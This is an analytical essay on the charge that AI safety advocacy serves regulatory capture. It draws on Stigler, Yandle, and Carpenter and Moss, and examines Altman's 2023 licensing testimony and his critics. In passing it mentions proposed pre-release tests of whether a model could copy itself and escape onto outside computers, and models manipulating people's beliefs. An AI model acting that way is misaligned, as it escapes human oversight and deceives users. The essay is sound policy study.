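# The charge that AI safety advocacy serves regulatory capture

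## What regulatory capture means and how the charge can be tested

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from an industry's influence on the people who make or enforce the rules. In debates about artificial intelligence, the term is mostly an accusation. People who work on what they call AI safety warn that advanced systems could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping human control, and many of them ask governments for rules. Since 2023, investors, open-source developers, AI ethics scholars and government officials have replied that these warnings help the leading companies, or incumbents, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They argue that the resulting rules will keep rivals out, or that the companies will end up writing them. Critics made the charge against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,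 when he called for government licences in May 2023, and against proposals for testing, for blocking releases and for a joint slowdown in 2026.

Those proposals vary widely, and critics also mean different things by capture. Economists had debated the idea for half a century before anyone applied it to AI.

### Where the idea comes from

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. The state has the power to coerce, which no private firm has, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from it: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products, and price-fixing. Newcomers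 can claim a share of cash, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gain with the firms already in the industry. US oil import quotas, for example, cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. Half that sum in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry if refiners had not had to split it with every firm that entered refining afterwards.

Economists call such a limit a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or legal condition that newcomers must meet and that established firms have already met or can easily bear. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938. Critics of AI licensing usually have this kind of barrier in mind.

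Even on Stigler's account, big firms do not get everything they want. Small firms have more political influence than their sales would suggest, and the oil import quotas reflected this. The smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. An AI bill that exempts small developers would fit that pattern.

This account leaves out campaigners. ProMarket, an economics publication, notes that Stigler's framework does not easily explain how environmental groups shape environmental law, though they plainly do. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, includes such groups. While reviewing proposed federal regulations, Yandle was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and were sometimes afraid of losing them. He used Sunday closing laws as his model. Baptists support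 these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they shut the legal competition for a day. The two groups don't need to meet or like each other for the law to pass.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the Baptists and bootleggers scheme to AI. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists, many of them "undoubtedly sincere", and incumbent developers as the bootleggers. It argues that the resulting rules favour large firms as much as if those firms had lobbied for them on their own.

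Later scholars added an opposite form of capture, in which firms use their influence to weaken rules or stop agencies from enforcing them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture. One tool is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators used it to stop state mortgage laws from applying to the institutions they supervised. In the book's closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably considerably more common than pressure to expand it. The literature on how firms exert influence had also widened well beyond Stigler's market for favours. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models of officials who hope for industry jobs, lobbyists who supply selected information, and outright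 threats.

For AI, this means a company that blocks a safety bill may be as good an example of capture as one that asks for licensing. The accusers also need scrutiny, since investors and rival developers are industry actors too. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups tended to call a process captured when they had failed to get the outcome they wanted.

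### A definition, and the trouble with "the public interest"

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. These include lobbying, donations, jobs for former officials, control over what information officials see, and money for academics whom officials consult. The definition covers both strong rules and weak ones.

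Influence alone therefore does not amount to capture. Regulators of a technical industry need information that only the industry has, and if companies persuade a legislature to pass a good rule, the public has lost nothing. A bad rule does not prove capture either. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* mentions laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence as other causes of policies that favour some interests over others.

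Carpenter and Moss define capture more strictly than Wei and colleagues, requiring that firms knowingly push a rule away from the public interest. An executive might sincerely but wrongly believe that only licensed companies should train powerful models, and persuade a legislature of it. That could be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition but not under Carpenter and Moss's. This difference matters in AI because the two sides dispute sincerity, and the looser definition at least allows someone to study outcomes without first establishing intent.

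Both definitions depend on "the public interest". Engstrom (2013) observes that anyone who alleges capture must first say what the public interest is, and so must work out what policy would have looked like without the industry's influence. Carpenter and Moss let the accuser choose a theory of the public interest, but ask the accuser to state it openly enough for others to refute. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry, and that the industry's own actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

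Simple algebra from Moss and Carpenter shows where AI disputes get stuck. Let *B* be the benefit of a rule, *K* its ordinary cost, and *C* the further loss that capture causes. Setting their cutoff at zero for simplicity, the rule is worth having without capture if *B* − *K* is positive. Capture is weak if *B* − *K* − *C* is still positive, and strong if it is negative. With *B* at 10 and *K* at 4, a capture loss of 3 leaves the public better off by 3, so it makes sense to repair the rule. A loss of 7 leaves the public worse off by 1, so it makes sense to repeal the rule or replace it entirely.

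Most of the disagreement over AI safety rules is about *B*. Someone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe puts *B* very high and will accept a lot of *C*. Someone who thinks the danger is fanciful puts *B* near zero, so even a rule that no company influenced fails the test. The two could agree entirely on who lobbied whom and still disagree about whether a rule was worth keeping.

### Three claims under one name

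The charge can be about motive, that advocates warn of danger because it pays, or about effect, that safety rules entrench the incumbents whatever anyone intended. A third complaint, about the agenda, is that talk of catastrophe crowds out rules on harms that AI already does, such as discrimination by automated systems. People often treat the three as one claim, but testing each requires different evidence.

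The best evidence on the **motive claim** would be internal documents, or a comparison of a company's public statements with its lobbyists' private requests. A company that praises regulation publicly but opposes a bill privately may well be self-interested, but it seems to want credit for supporting regulation without having to comply with it, rather than to want that bill as a barrier against rivals.

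Even a candid private letter is limited evidence of capture. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, since the commission could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss note that it proves only that one interested observer predicted they would. Most claims about motives in AI rest on weaker evidence, namely that the company stands to gain. There is also some evidence against these claims. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) writes that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory moats in recent decades. However, he also expects regulators to defer to the firms they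 oversee, without any corruption, because the firms know more.

The **effect claim** can hold even if no one acted in bad faith. Dickinson (2026) makes a general version of it in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that laws written for a particular technology tend to favour incumbents because a few organised firms get the benefits while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. Testing such a claim would involve looking at which firms a rule covers, what compliance costs them relative to their size, and who enters or leaves the market afterwards, compared with what would have happened without the rule.

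An incumbent's gain from a regulation is not enough to show capture. Stigler was willing to infer a law's purpose from its winners, but the economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves money around, so a search for winners almost always finds some. Moss and Carpenter give the example of American radio in 1927, when the federal regulator refused to widen the broadcast band. The decision benefited established stations and became a textbook case of capture, but a later study found no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters, and listeners and manufacturers had also backed the decision.

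The details of a rule can be stronger evidence of capture. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's payload at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and at 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler reasonably inferred that the railroads had influenced the rule, since a truck does no more damage to the road when it competes with a railroad.

Testing the **agenda claim** means looking at what gets attention in hearings, bills, staffing and research funding. The difficult step is showing that a rule on present harms failed because concern about catastrophe displaced it. The total amount of attention may not be fixed, and a frightening hearing might just as well win votes for an ordinary consumer-protection bill. The agenda claim is also in tension with the effect claim in practice. An investor may call a hearing "capture" because it will lead to too much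 regulation, while an ethics scholar may use the same word for the same hearing because it will lead to too little of the right kind.

### Why motive does not settle the matter

Finding out whether closing the bars on Sunday does any good requires studying drinking, because the bootlegger's profit isn't evidence either way. Carpenter and Moss even allow that a rule made entirely to serve an industry could still leave the public better off than no rule.

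The economist Sam Peltzman, as described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), points out that rules with respectable aims can also favor large firms, which bear the costs more easily. Drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which is hard on small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

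The mechanism is the fixed cost. Suppose a safety rule costs every covered firm $2 million a year, regardless of size. Then suppose the legislature exempts firms with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0 |
| $499 million | 0.4% | 0 |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

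Without the exemption, the small firm gives up a fifth of its revenue, a share a thousand times larger than the giant's. The exemption removes the small firm's burden completely, but it creates a step at $500 million in revenue. A firm just under that line that makes one more sale owes $2 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $10 million in revenue to earn that back, so it would be better off staying just under the line than growing to anywhere between $500 million and $510 million. A firm just over the line also pays twenty times the share of revenue that the giant pays. These firms are mid-sized challengers, which may threaten an incumbent more than a start-up does. Legislators can soften the step by phasing duties in as a firm grows.

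Unlike in the example, real compliance costs rise somewhat with company size, since a bigger company has more models to test. And if a newcomer must spend $1 billion on training to compete, $2 million in compliance costs adds only 0.2 percent to the cost of entering the market. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues made a similar point about billion-dollar training runs. A fixed cost of $2 million therefore matters mainly when a rule covers firms that spend far less than $1 billion.

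### Which models a rule reaches

Many AI safety proposals try to avoid this by covering only frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Lawmakers need a measurable stand-in for capability, and they usually use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, a high threshold exempts everyone else.

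Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, as chips and methods improve. A threshold that covers only the largest companies today will therefore cover smaller firms later unless someone keeps raising it, and some of those firms may lack the staff to comply. A threshold can also fail to cover frontier models. Developers learned to make reasoning models by giving a finished language model a further round of training. Many of the thresholds then in use would have missed these models, although they were plainly at the frontier. Ball proposes regulating the leading companies themselves, whichever models they build, and he concedes that the design then has to address capture.

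Open-weight models raise a separate difficulty because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The developer often cannot see what users do with the copies, and a malicious user can frequently remove the safeguards with little computing power. If a law requires developers to monitor use or guarantee that safeguards stay in place, a company that keeps its model on its own servers can pay to comply, but an open-weight developer may be unable to comply at any price. A revenue-based exemption would not help a large firm that publishes its weights. In this case, the effect claim does not depend on how much compliance costs.

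### From disclosure to a single project

A rule can shut out a rival either by imposing costs on it or by giving someone the power to refuse it permission. AI safety proposals vary widely in how much of this power to refuse they create.

| Measure | What it involves | Who can refuse permission |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish safety plans, test results or accidents | Nobody |
| Reporting | Developers or chip owners tell a government about large training runs or the location of chips | Nobody |
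| Testing | Developers or outside experts check a model for dangerous abilities | Nobody, unless release depends on the result |
| Power to block | Officials may stop or withdraw a particular model | The officials, case by case |
| Licensing | Developers need approval before they build or release | The licensing body |
| Single joint project | One project builds the most powerful systems and others may not | Whoever controls the project |

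Disclosure and reporting are monitoring measures, which make developers or chip owners provide information or submit to tracking but give nobody the power to refuse permission. A power to block, a licence and a single project are centralizing measures, which limit who may build or release powerful AI. Testing can belong to either group. It is monitoring if a government laboratory examines a model and publishes what it finds, but it is in effect licensing if the developer has to wait for the laboratory's approval.

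When an agency does nothing, a model can be released if the agency only has the power to block it, but not if the model needs a licence. An understaffed licensing agency can therefore hold up a newcomer for months without ever deciding against it. A company with a large legal department will usually cope better with that delay.

Stigler's kind of capture requires a barrier to entry, so it is probably more common among centralizing measures. Monitoring measures are vulnerable to corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules. For example, they can shape a disclosure law so that it requires only what they already publish, then cite the law as evidence that the government is dealing with the problem.

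Testing the charge against a particular proposal requires knowing what the measure would have made developers do and whom it covered, including any exemptions and limits on its scope. It also requires knowing who supported and opposed the measure, in private as well as in public where the record allows, who, if anyone, could have refused a developer permission, and what happened in the end. A bill that never became law cannot have entrenched anyone, though the fight over it may still show which companies wanted it.

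## Sam Altman's 2023 proposal to license powerful models

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful AI models. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them" (Hendrix, 2023). Altman had dined with more than 60 members of the House the night before (Washington Examiner, 2023). Two people at the hearing warned that the industry would capture its own regulator, and other critics made the same warning within days.

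### What Altman asked for

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, and Altman's reply was the clearest statement of the proposal. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Safety standards would include tests that a model had to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts, and not only the company or the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job and promised to send the senator a longer list of tests.

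The proposal would have centralized control over powerful models, because the agency could refuse permission. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that the threat of being put out of business would encourage companies to behave well, Altman agreed that the agency should have the power to shut them down.

In the looser, written version of his proposal, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities. Registration alone would be a monitoring measure, so this wording left room for something weaker than a licence. He also wanted a broad range of experts and organizations to develop the safety standards and keep them up to date. That would have stopped any one company from writing the standards alone, though OpenAI would presumably have taken part.

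Altman was vaguer about which models would need a licence. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of training computation, which would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on dangerous capabilities, and when pressed he named manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create new biological agents. But he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, and not for what models could do at the time.

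These answers are hard to reconcile. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had said that one of his greatest concerns was the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade, so a persuasion threshold might already have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The Washington Examiner assumed that ChatGPT would need a licence, which is a fair reading of Altman's answer to Ossoff but the opposite of what he told Hirono.

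Altman was more consistent about small developers. He said repeatedly that he did not want to slow down start-ups, open-source projects or independent researchers, and that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. When Senator Peter Welch asked how an agency might go wrong, Altman described a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't", raising the barrier-to-entry objection before any other witness did. He added that smaller developers would still have to "comply with things", but did not specify the requirements.

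Altman's exchange with Senator Cory Booker, who was worried about corporate concentration, offers more support for the charge. Altman expected only a few companies to be able to train frontier models, and he saw some benefit in that because regulators would have fewer developers to watch. But he attributed the small number to the cost of training, not the law, and he also said there had to be enough developers for consumers to have a choice.

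### Marcus and Montgomery

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, wanted tougher rules, modeled on those of the Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a system to a hundred million people, for example, a developer would have to argue that its benefits outweighed its harms and satisfy outside scientists. An agency would monitor the system after release and could order a recall.

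Marcus would have required licences based on the size of a product's audience, so his scheme would have covered products like ChatGPT immediately, whereas Altman's might not have applied until more powerful systems were built. Marcus also criticised OpenAI, telling the senators that it had drifted from its founding mission and become largely beholden to Microsoft. His support for licensing shows that someone could want it without standing to gain from OpenAI's position. Two campaign groups, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, are further examples, having supported a tiered federal licensing system in the institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*.

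Drug approval may be a poor template, though. In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell find several places where it fits frontier models badly if applied simplistically. For example, it is difficult to say what the regulated product is, whereas a drug trial has a defined pill and usually a defined disease. The harms are also too uncertain for anyone to put reliable odds on them.

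Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. When Graham asked whether the United States needed an agency for AI, she said she didn't think so. She conceded "potentially, yes" on licences for some systems. Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble, specialised agency, and she answered "absolutely". IBM was far older than OpenAI and could easily have paid for a licence, yet it supported a regulator only after repeated questioning, so the established firms evidently did not all want the same rule.

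Answering Welch straight after Altman, Marcus warned of "regulatory capture", a regime that was "more like greenwashing" and whose only real effect was to keep small companies out by burdening them. Senator Josh Hawley said more bluntly that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate. He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law had gaps. Hawley's distrust of agencies did not prevent him from later joining Senator Richard Blumenthal in proposing a licensing system.

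### The first objections

Much of the early criticism concerned cost and delay. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told the Washington Examiner that start-ups might lack the time or money for the legal process, and that licences could severely limit open-source work. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, told The Verge that regulation "invariably favours incumbents". Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, compared a licence for training models to a licence for writing code.

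Altman had proposed requiring a licence only for models above a threshold, so a start-up below it would not have needed one. These objections would have been very strong if he had proposed licensing the training of every model. The critics could fairly reply that nobody knew where the threshold was, and that a growing challenger would need a licence just as it began to threaten OpenAI. Mostaque and Delangue also had businesses to protect. Before the hearing, Stability AI had sent the Senate a paper on the importance of open models, as beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing* noted. Later in 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun made the same criticism.

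Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, was more sympathetic to licensing than Delangue was. She told The Verge that she could imagine licensing individual developers to train models above some threshold, much as a profession licenses its members.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, feared that licences would be too easy to get, and that a company could announce that it was licensed and carry on without facing "any real liability when these systems go wrong". Whether a licence protects its holder from liability would depend on the statute, since Congress can require approval and still let injured people sue. Altman did not ask for such protection. He told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230, the law that spares online platforms from liability for what their users post, and he said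 that companies should bear clear responsibility. West's fear about what licensing could become after years of lobbying is reasonable, but it is not evidence of what Altman wanted.

Mostaque thought the licence would be too burdensome, while West thought it would be too lenient. Both could be right if the paperwork were tedious for a newcomer but routine for OpenAI's lawyers, which is roughly what Marcus had described.

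A third objection was that the new agency might itself be "compromised by the technology industry", as an article in The Conversation put it. The article argued that Congress should license auditors instead of companies. Companies would then need no licence, so an agency could not hold back a rival by delaying one. The article also recommended wider use of the risk framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. But auditors can also become too lenient, and the article itself warned of narrow audits that promote only the appearance of compliance. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* similarly favoured reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight, because officials could then check companies' claims without a huge staff.

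Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had spent most of his career in law enforcement, said Congress could create ten agencies, but the companies would "run circles around 'em" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. An agency without that expertise would have to rely on the companies it licensed to provide it.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's case

On 10 June 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published the most developed early argument against licences, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They treat licensing as a kind of non-proliferation, in which only approved organizations may build state-of-the-art models.

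Kapoor and Narayanan question whether licensing is feasible, because malicious developers can ignore the law. A government would have to look for unlicensed training, perhaps by making data centres report customers who use a great deal of computing power. But the know-how is already public, and training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the most capable open language models at the time of writing, needed 384 specialised chips for 60 days, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. As costs fall, the government has to watch ever smaller customers, and foreign governments have to do the same. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that licensing only the most powerful models might be more workable, but they think it would gain a few years at most.

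The Falcon estimate is roughly right. Running 384 chips for 60 days comes to about 553,000 chip-hours, and Amazon's hourly price for one such chip ranged from $1.44 to $4.10. That gives a total between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, and large customers usually pay less than the hourly rate.

How long a licence would delay the spread of powerful models depends heavily on how fast training costs fall. A 44-fold fall over seven years is a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that pace, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about eight and a half years. Dean Ball estimates a tenfold fall within roughly a year, and at that pace it would take about two years. Someone who expects AI to help with biological weapons might consider even two years well worth having if governments used them to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan seem to assume, without argument, that a few years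 are worthless, but a reader who fears catastrophe won't share that assumption.

The legal obstacles to licensing look smaller. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give models some protection in the United States but does not rule out licensing. Due process would require the government to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in a model, which it could do through careful drafting.

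Second, Kapoor and Narayanan claim that licences would concentrate the industry and so make several risks worse. If thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. If every employer screens CVs with the same model, an applicant rejected by one may be rejected by all. The few developers would decide what chatbots may say, and could influence what users think through the chatbots' apparent opinions. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

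A licence could crush competition even if it could not be enforced, because honest start-ups would obey it and criminals would not. This argument is strongest for a low threshold, which would cover many small developers. A high threshold would affect few start-ups, and the companies it covered would be few, conspicuous and easier to police because of their enormous data centres. Kapoor and Narayanan's objections are therefore strongest against a broad licence, which Altman said he did not want.

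The concentration they cite also has causes other than licensing. They point out that thousands of applications already relied on GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, though no law had caused this. Licensing might have made the concentration worse, but most of the risks on the list would remain without it.

They also write that the lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture". No policy existed yet in June 2023, so the lobbying could at most have been an attempt at capture.

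### What OpenAI did before and after

If Altman wanted licences to keep out rivals, OpenAI should have favoured a low threshold for requiring them and pushed harder as rivals caught up. A company that wanted credit for welcoming regulation without being constrained by it would propose strict rules for a later date, resist rules on the products it was selling, and drop the subject once Congress lost interest. OpenAI's record looks much more like the second pattern, although some of it is also consistent with sincerity.

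Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI co-founders published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which used "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than AGI. It proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict release. Companies and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" would need no licence or audit.

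That exemption is the best evidence against the barrier theory, because a firm trying to shut out start-ups would be unlikely to exempt them in writing. But it also exempted OpenAI. The post compared the risks of current systems to those of other internet technologies and considered society's existing approaches appropriate, so the strict rules would have placed no burden on OpenAI that year. Quartz noted that it was unclear which models would fall below the threshold. The post also suggested two more drastic measures, either of which could have benefited the leading companies: a joint project run by major governments that existing efforts would join, and an agreed limit on how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year.

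Altman opposed one restriction that might have protected OpenAI's lead. The Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which would have stopped rivals from overtaking GPT-4. OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in that time, so the pause would have disrupted its work little. But Altman told Hawley that a pause was the wrong approach and that safety standards and audits mattered more. He also told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI. This weakens the crudest claim about his motives, that he wanted licensing for personal profit, but it is little evidence about the company's interests.

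The evidence from Europe is worse for OpenAI. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME report, used European Commission documents to show what the company had asked for in private. During 2022 OpenAI repeatedly argued that the EU's planned AI Act should not class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that brought duties on transparency and human oversight. In a seven-page paper from September 2022, OpenAI asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose output people could mistake for human work. It also sought exemptions for some uses in education and employment.

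The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment and gave powerful general models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. The extent of OpenAI's influence is uncertain, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested the paper, that it concerned an earlier draft of the law, and that the company supported the EU's goals.

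OpenAI sent the paper eight months before the Senate hearing and two months before ChatGPT came out, so it does not prove that Altman was saying one thing in Washington while his staff said another in Brussels. But in May 2023, the month of the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew. OpenAI's positions in Washington and Brussels are compatible, since in both places it wanted light rules for the models it already sold.

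This supports the charge of corrosive capture, in which companies weaken a rule, but not the charge that OpenAI wanted a barrier to entry. The lighter rules would also have helped small developers of general-purpose models, though perhaps not small firms that build products on those models. Perrigo notes that Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to a risky use, rather than on the often larger companies that supply the model. An incumbent can thus benefit from a weaker rule at a smaller firm's expense, which is often overlooked in discussions of licences and barriers.

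Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee, asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). The question was loaded, and Altman did not reject all regulation. He told another senator that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good", but that he had grown more afraid of it going too far. Still, two years earlier he had himself recommended a form of prior approval, a licence that depends on passing tests before release. When the four witnesses were asked whether NIST should set standards, the other three said yes, while Altman said this was unnecessary but might help.

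Altman's reversal is awkward both for those who accuse him of seeking regulatory capture and for those who think he was sincere. By 2025 ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, so OpenAI could have afforded a licence more easily than in 2023 and had a larger market position to protect. If the company wanted licences to keep out competitors, it had every reason to keep asking for them. But if Altman believed that only licensed developers should build the most powerful systems, he might have been expected to say so again, even to a hostile chairman, when those systems were two years closer.

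Altman said he had changed his position because he had learned more about how the world works. Competition with China may have contributed, since an American licence does not bind a Chinese rival, a danger he had named in 2023. Political convenience would explain the change equally well. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, changed his position too. He had echoed the call for licences in 2023, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, but in 2025, testifying alongside Altman, he agreed with Cruz that pre-approval would slow innovation. By then neither company was asking for the licensing agency, and Congress had not created it. When federal officials began to control the release of models in 2026, they used other powers.

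## Investors and open-source developers against licensing in 2023

Altman's testimony left open most of what a licence would require. Less than two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a possible system in much more detail. Four of the 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two listed Google DeepMind, one listed Microsoft, and another had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Most of the rest came from universities and think tanks. According to a note on the first page, neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorsed every claim. Even so, anyone who suspected the leading laboratories of writing their own rules could now cite the paper.

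The investor Marc Andreessen had attacked AI regulation in general a month before the paper appeared. Jeremy Howard, an open-source developer, replied to the paper within days. By the end of October, a second investor and two of the field's best-known researchers had joined the criticism.

### What "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed

Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules for general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. They worried that a developer might not notice a dangerous ability before release, that safeguards on a released model would fail, and that copies would spread. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

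Under the proposed safety standards, a developer would test a model for dangerous abilities, such as designing a biochemical weapon, and for how reliably it did what its user or developer intended. Outside experts would also examine the model. The results would determine how the developer could release it, with options ranging from unrestricted release to no release. If someone later discovered a significant new ability, the developer would repeat the assessment.

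Reporting could begin as voluntary disclosure. Governments could later make it compulsory, order audits, protect whistleblowers and require reports of serious accidents. Anderljung and colleagues thought governments could consider steps to get more of this information immediately.

They were much more hesitant about licensing. They thought it suited only the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They said that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. If the danger grew, a government might require a licence for wide release, as it does for drugs, and perhaps another for development, since someone could steal a model before its release. Subsidies could help smaller developers with the cost.

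The proposal was less tentative than this suggests. It advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to regulate, so the reprieve for existing systems might have been short. It also called for a supervisory authority that could shut serious offenders out of the market, which would give regulators a power to refuse permission even without a licensing system.

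The authors had anticipated the criticism about capture. They warned that regulators who know much less than the companies are prone to capture, and suggested waiting periods before former officials join the industry, staff rotation and independent expertise. They also conceded the risk that regulation could strengthen incumbents even when regulators are competent. They said its designers should actively work against this, but offered little to counter it beyond subsidies and light burdens for poorer developers.

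"Frontier AI Regulation" gave critics the most to object to in its treatment of open-weight models. It called open release an important public good, but suggested it might be prudent to hold back potentially dangerous frontier models "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". An open-weight developer might never meet that condition, because users can remove the safeguards from published weights.

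### The cartel argument

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) applied Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI, using Prohibition as his example where Yandle had used Sunday closing laws. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulatory barriers protected them from start-ups and open source, creating "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He argued that the bootleggers usually win and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong.

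His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, after which the banks that had been "too big to fail" grew much larger. But their growth after the law is weak evidence that the law caused it, because large banks had begun absorbing failing rivals in 2008, two years before Dodd-Frank.

Andreessen also counted people paid by universities, think tanks or activist groups to "foster AI panic" as bootleggers. That stretches the category too far. Yandle's bootlegger profits because the law shuts out competitors. A salaried researcher who warns about AI may have a reason to exaggerate, but gains nothing when a start-up fails to get a licence.

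Andreessen accepted that attacking people's motives was not enough, so he also argued that a machine has no goals and will not come alive. That argument does not address people who use AI to do harm, which he said was a real danger. For that danger, he said existing law already forbids hacking, terrorism and bioweapons, and governments should use AI for defence. He wanted "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". In Moss and Carpenter's algebra, he put the benefit of most safety rules near zero.

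Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, had better evidence that incumbents seek barriers. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, described a talk that September in which Gurley had his Los Angeles audience shout that regulation is the friend of the incumbent. Benchmark had invested in Tropos Networks, whose wireless equipment would have let cities offer free wi-fi downtown. According to Gurley, Verizon and Comcast used lobbyists to push bills through the Pennsylvania legislature that protected them from such challengers, and similar rules spread to other states. Gurley was an investor in the losing company, but he described a specific rule, firms that gained from it and lobbyists who asked for it.

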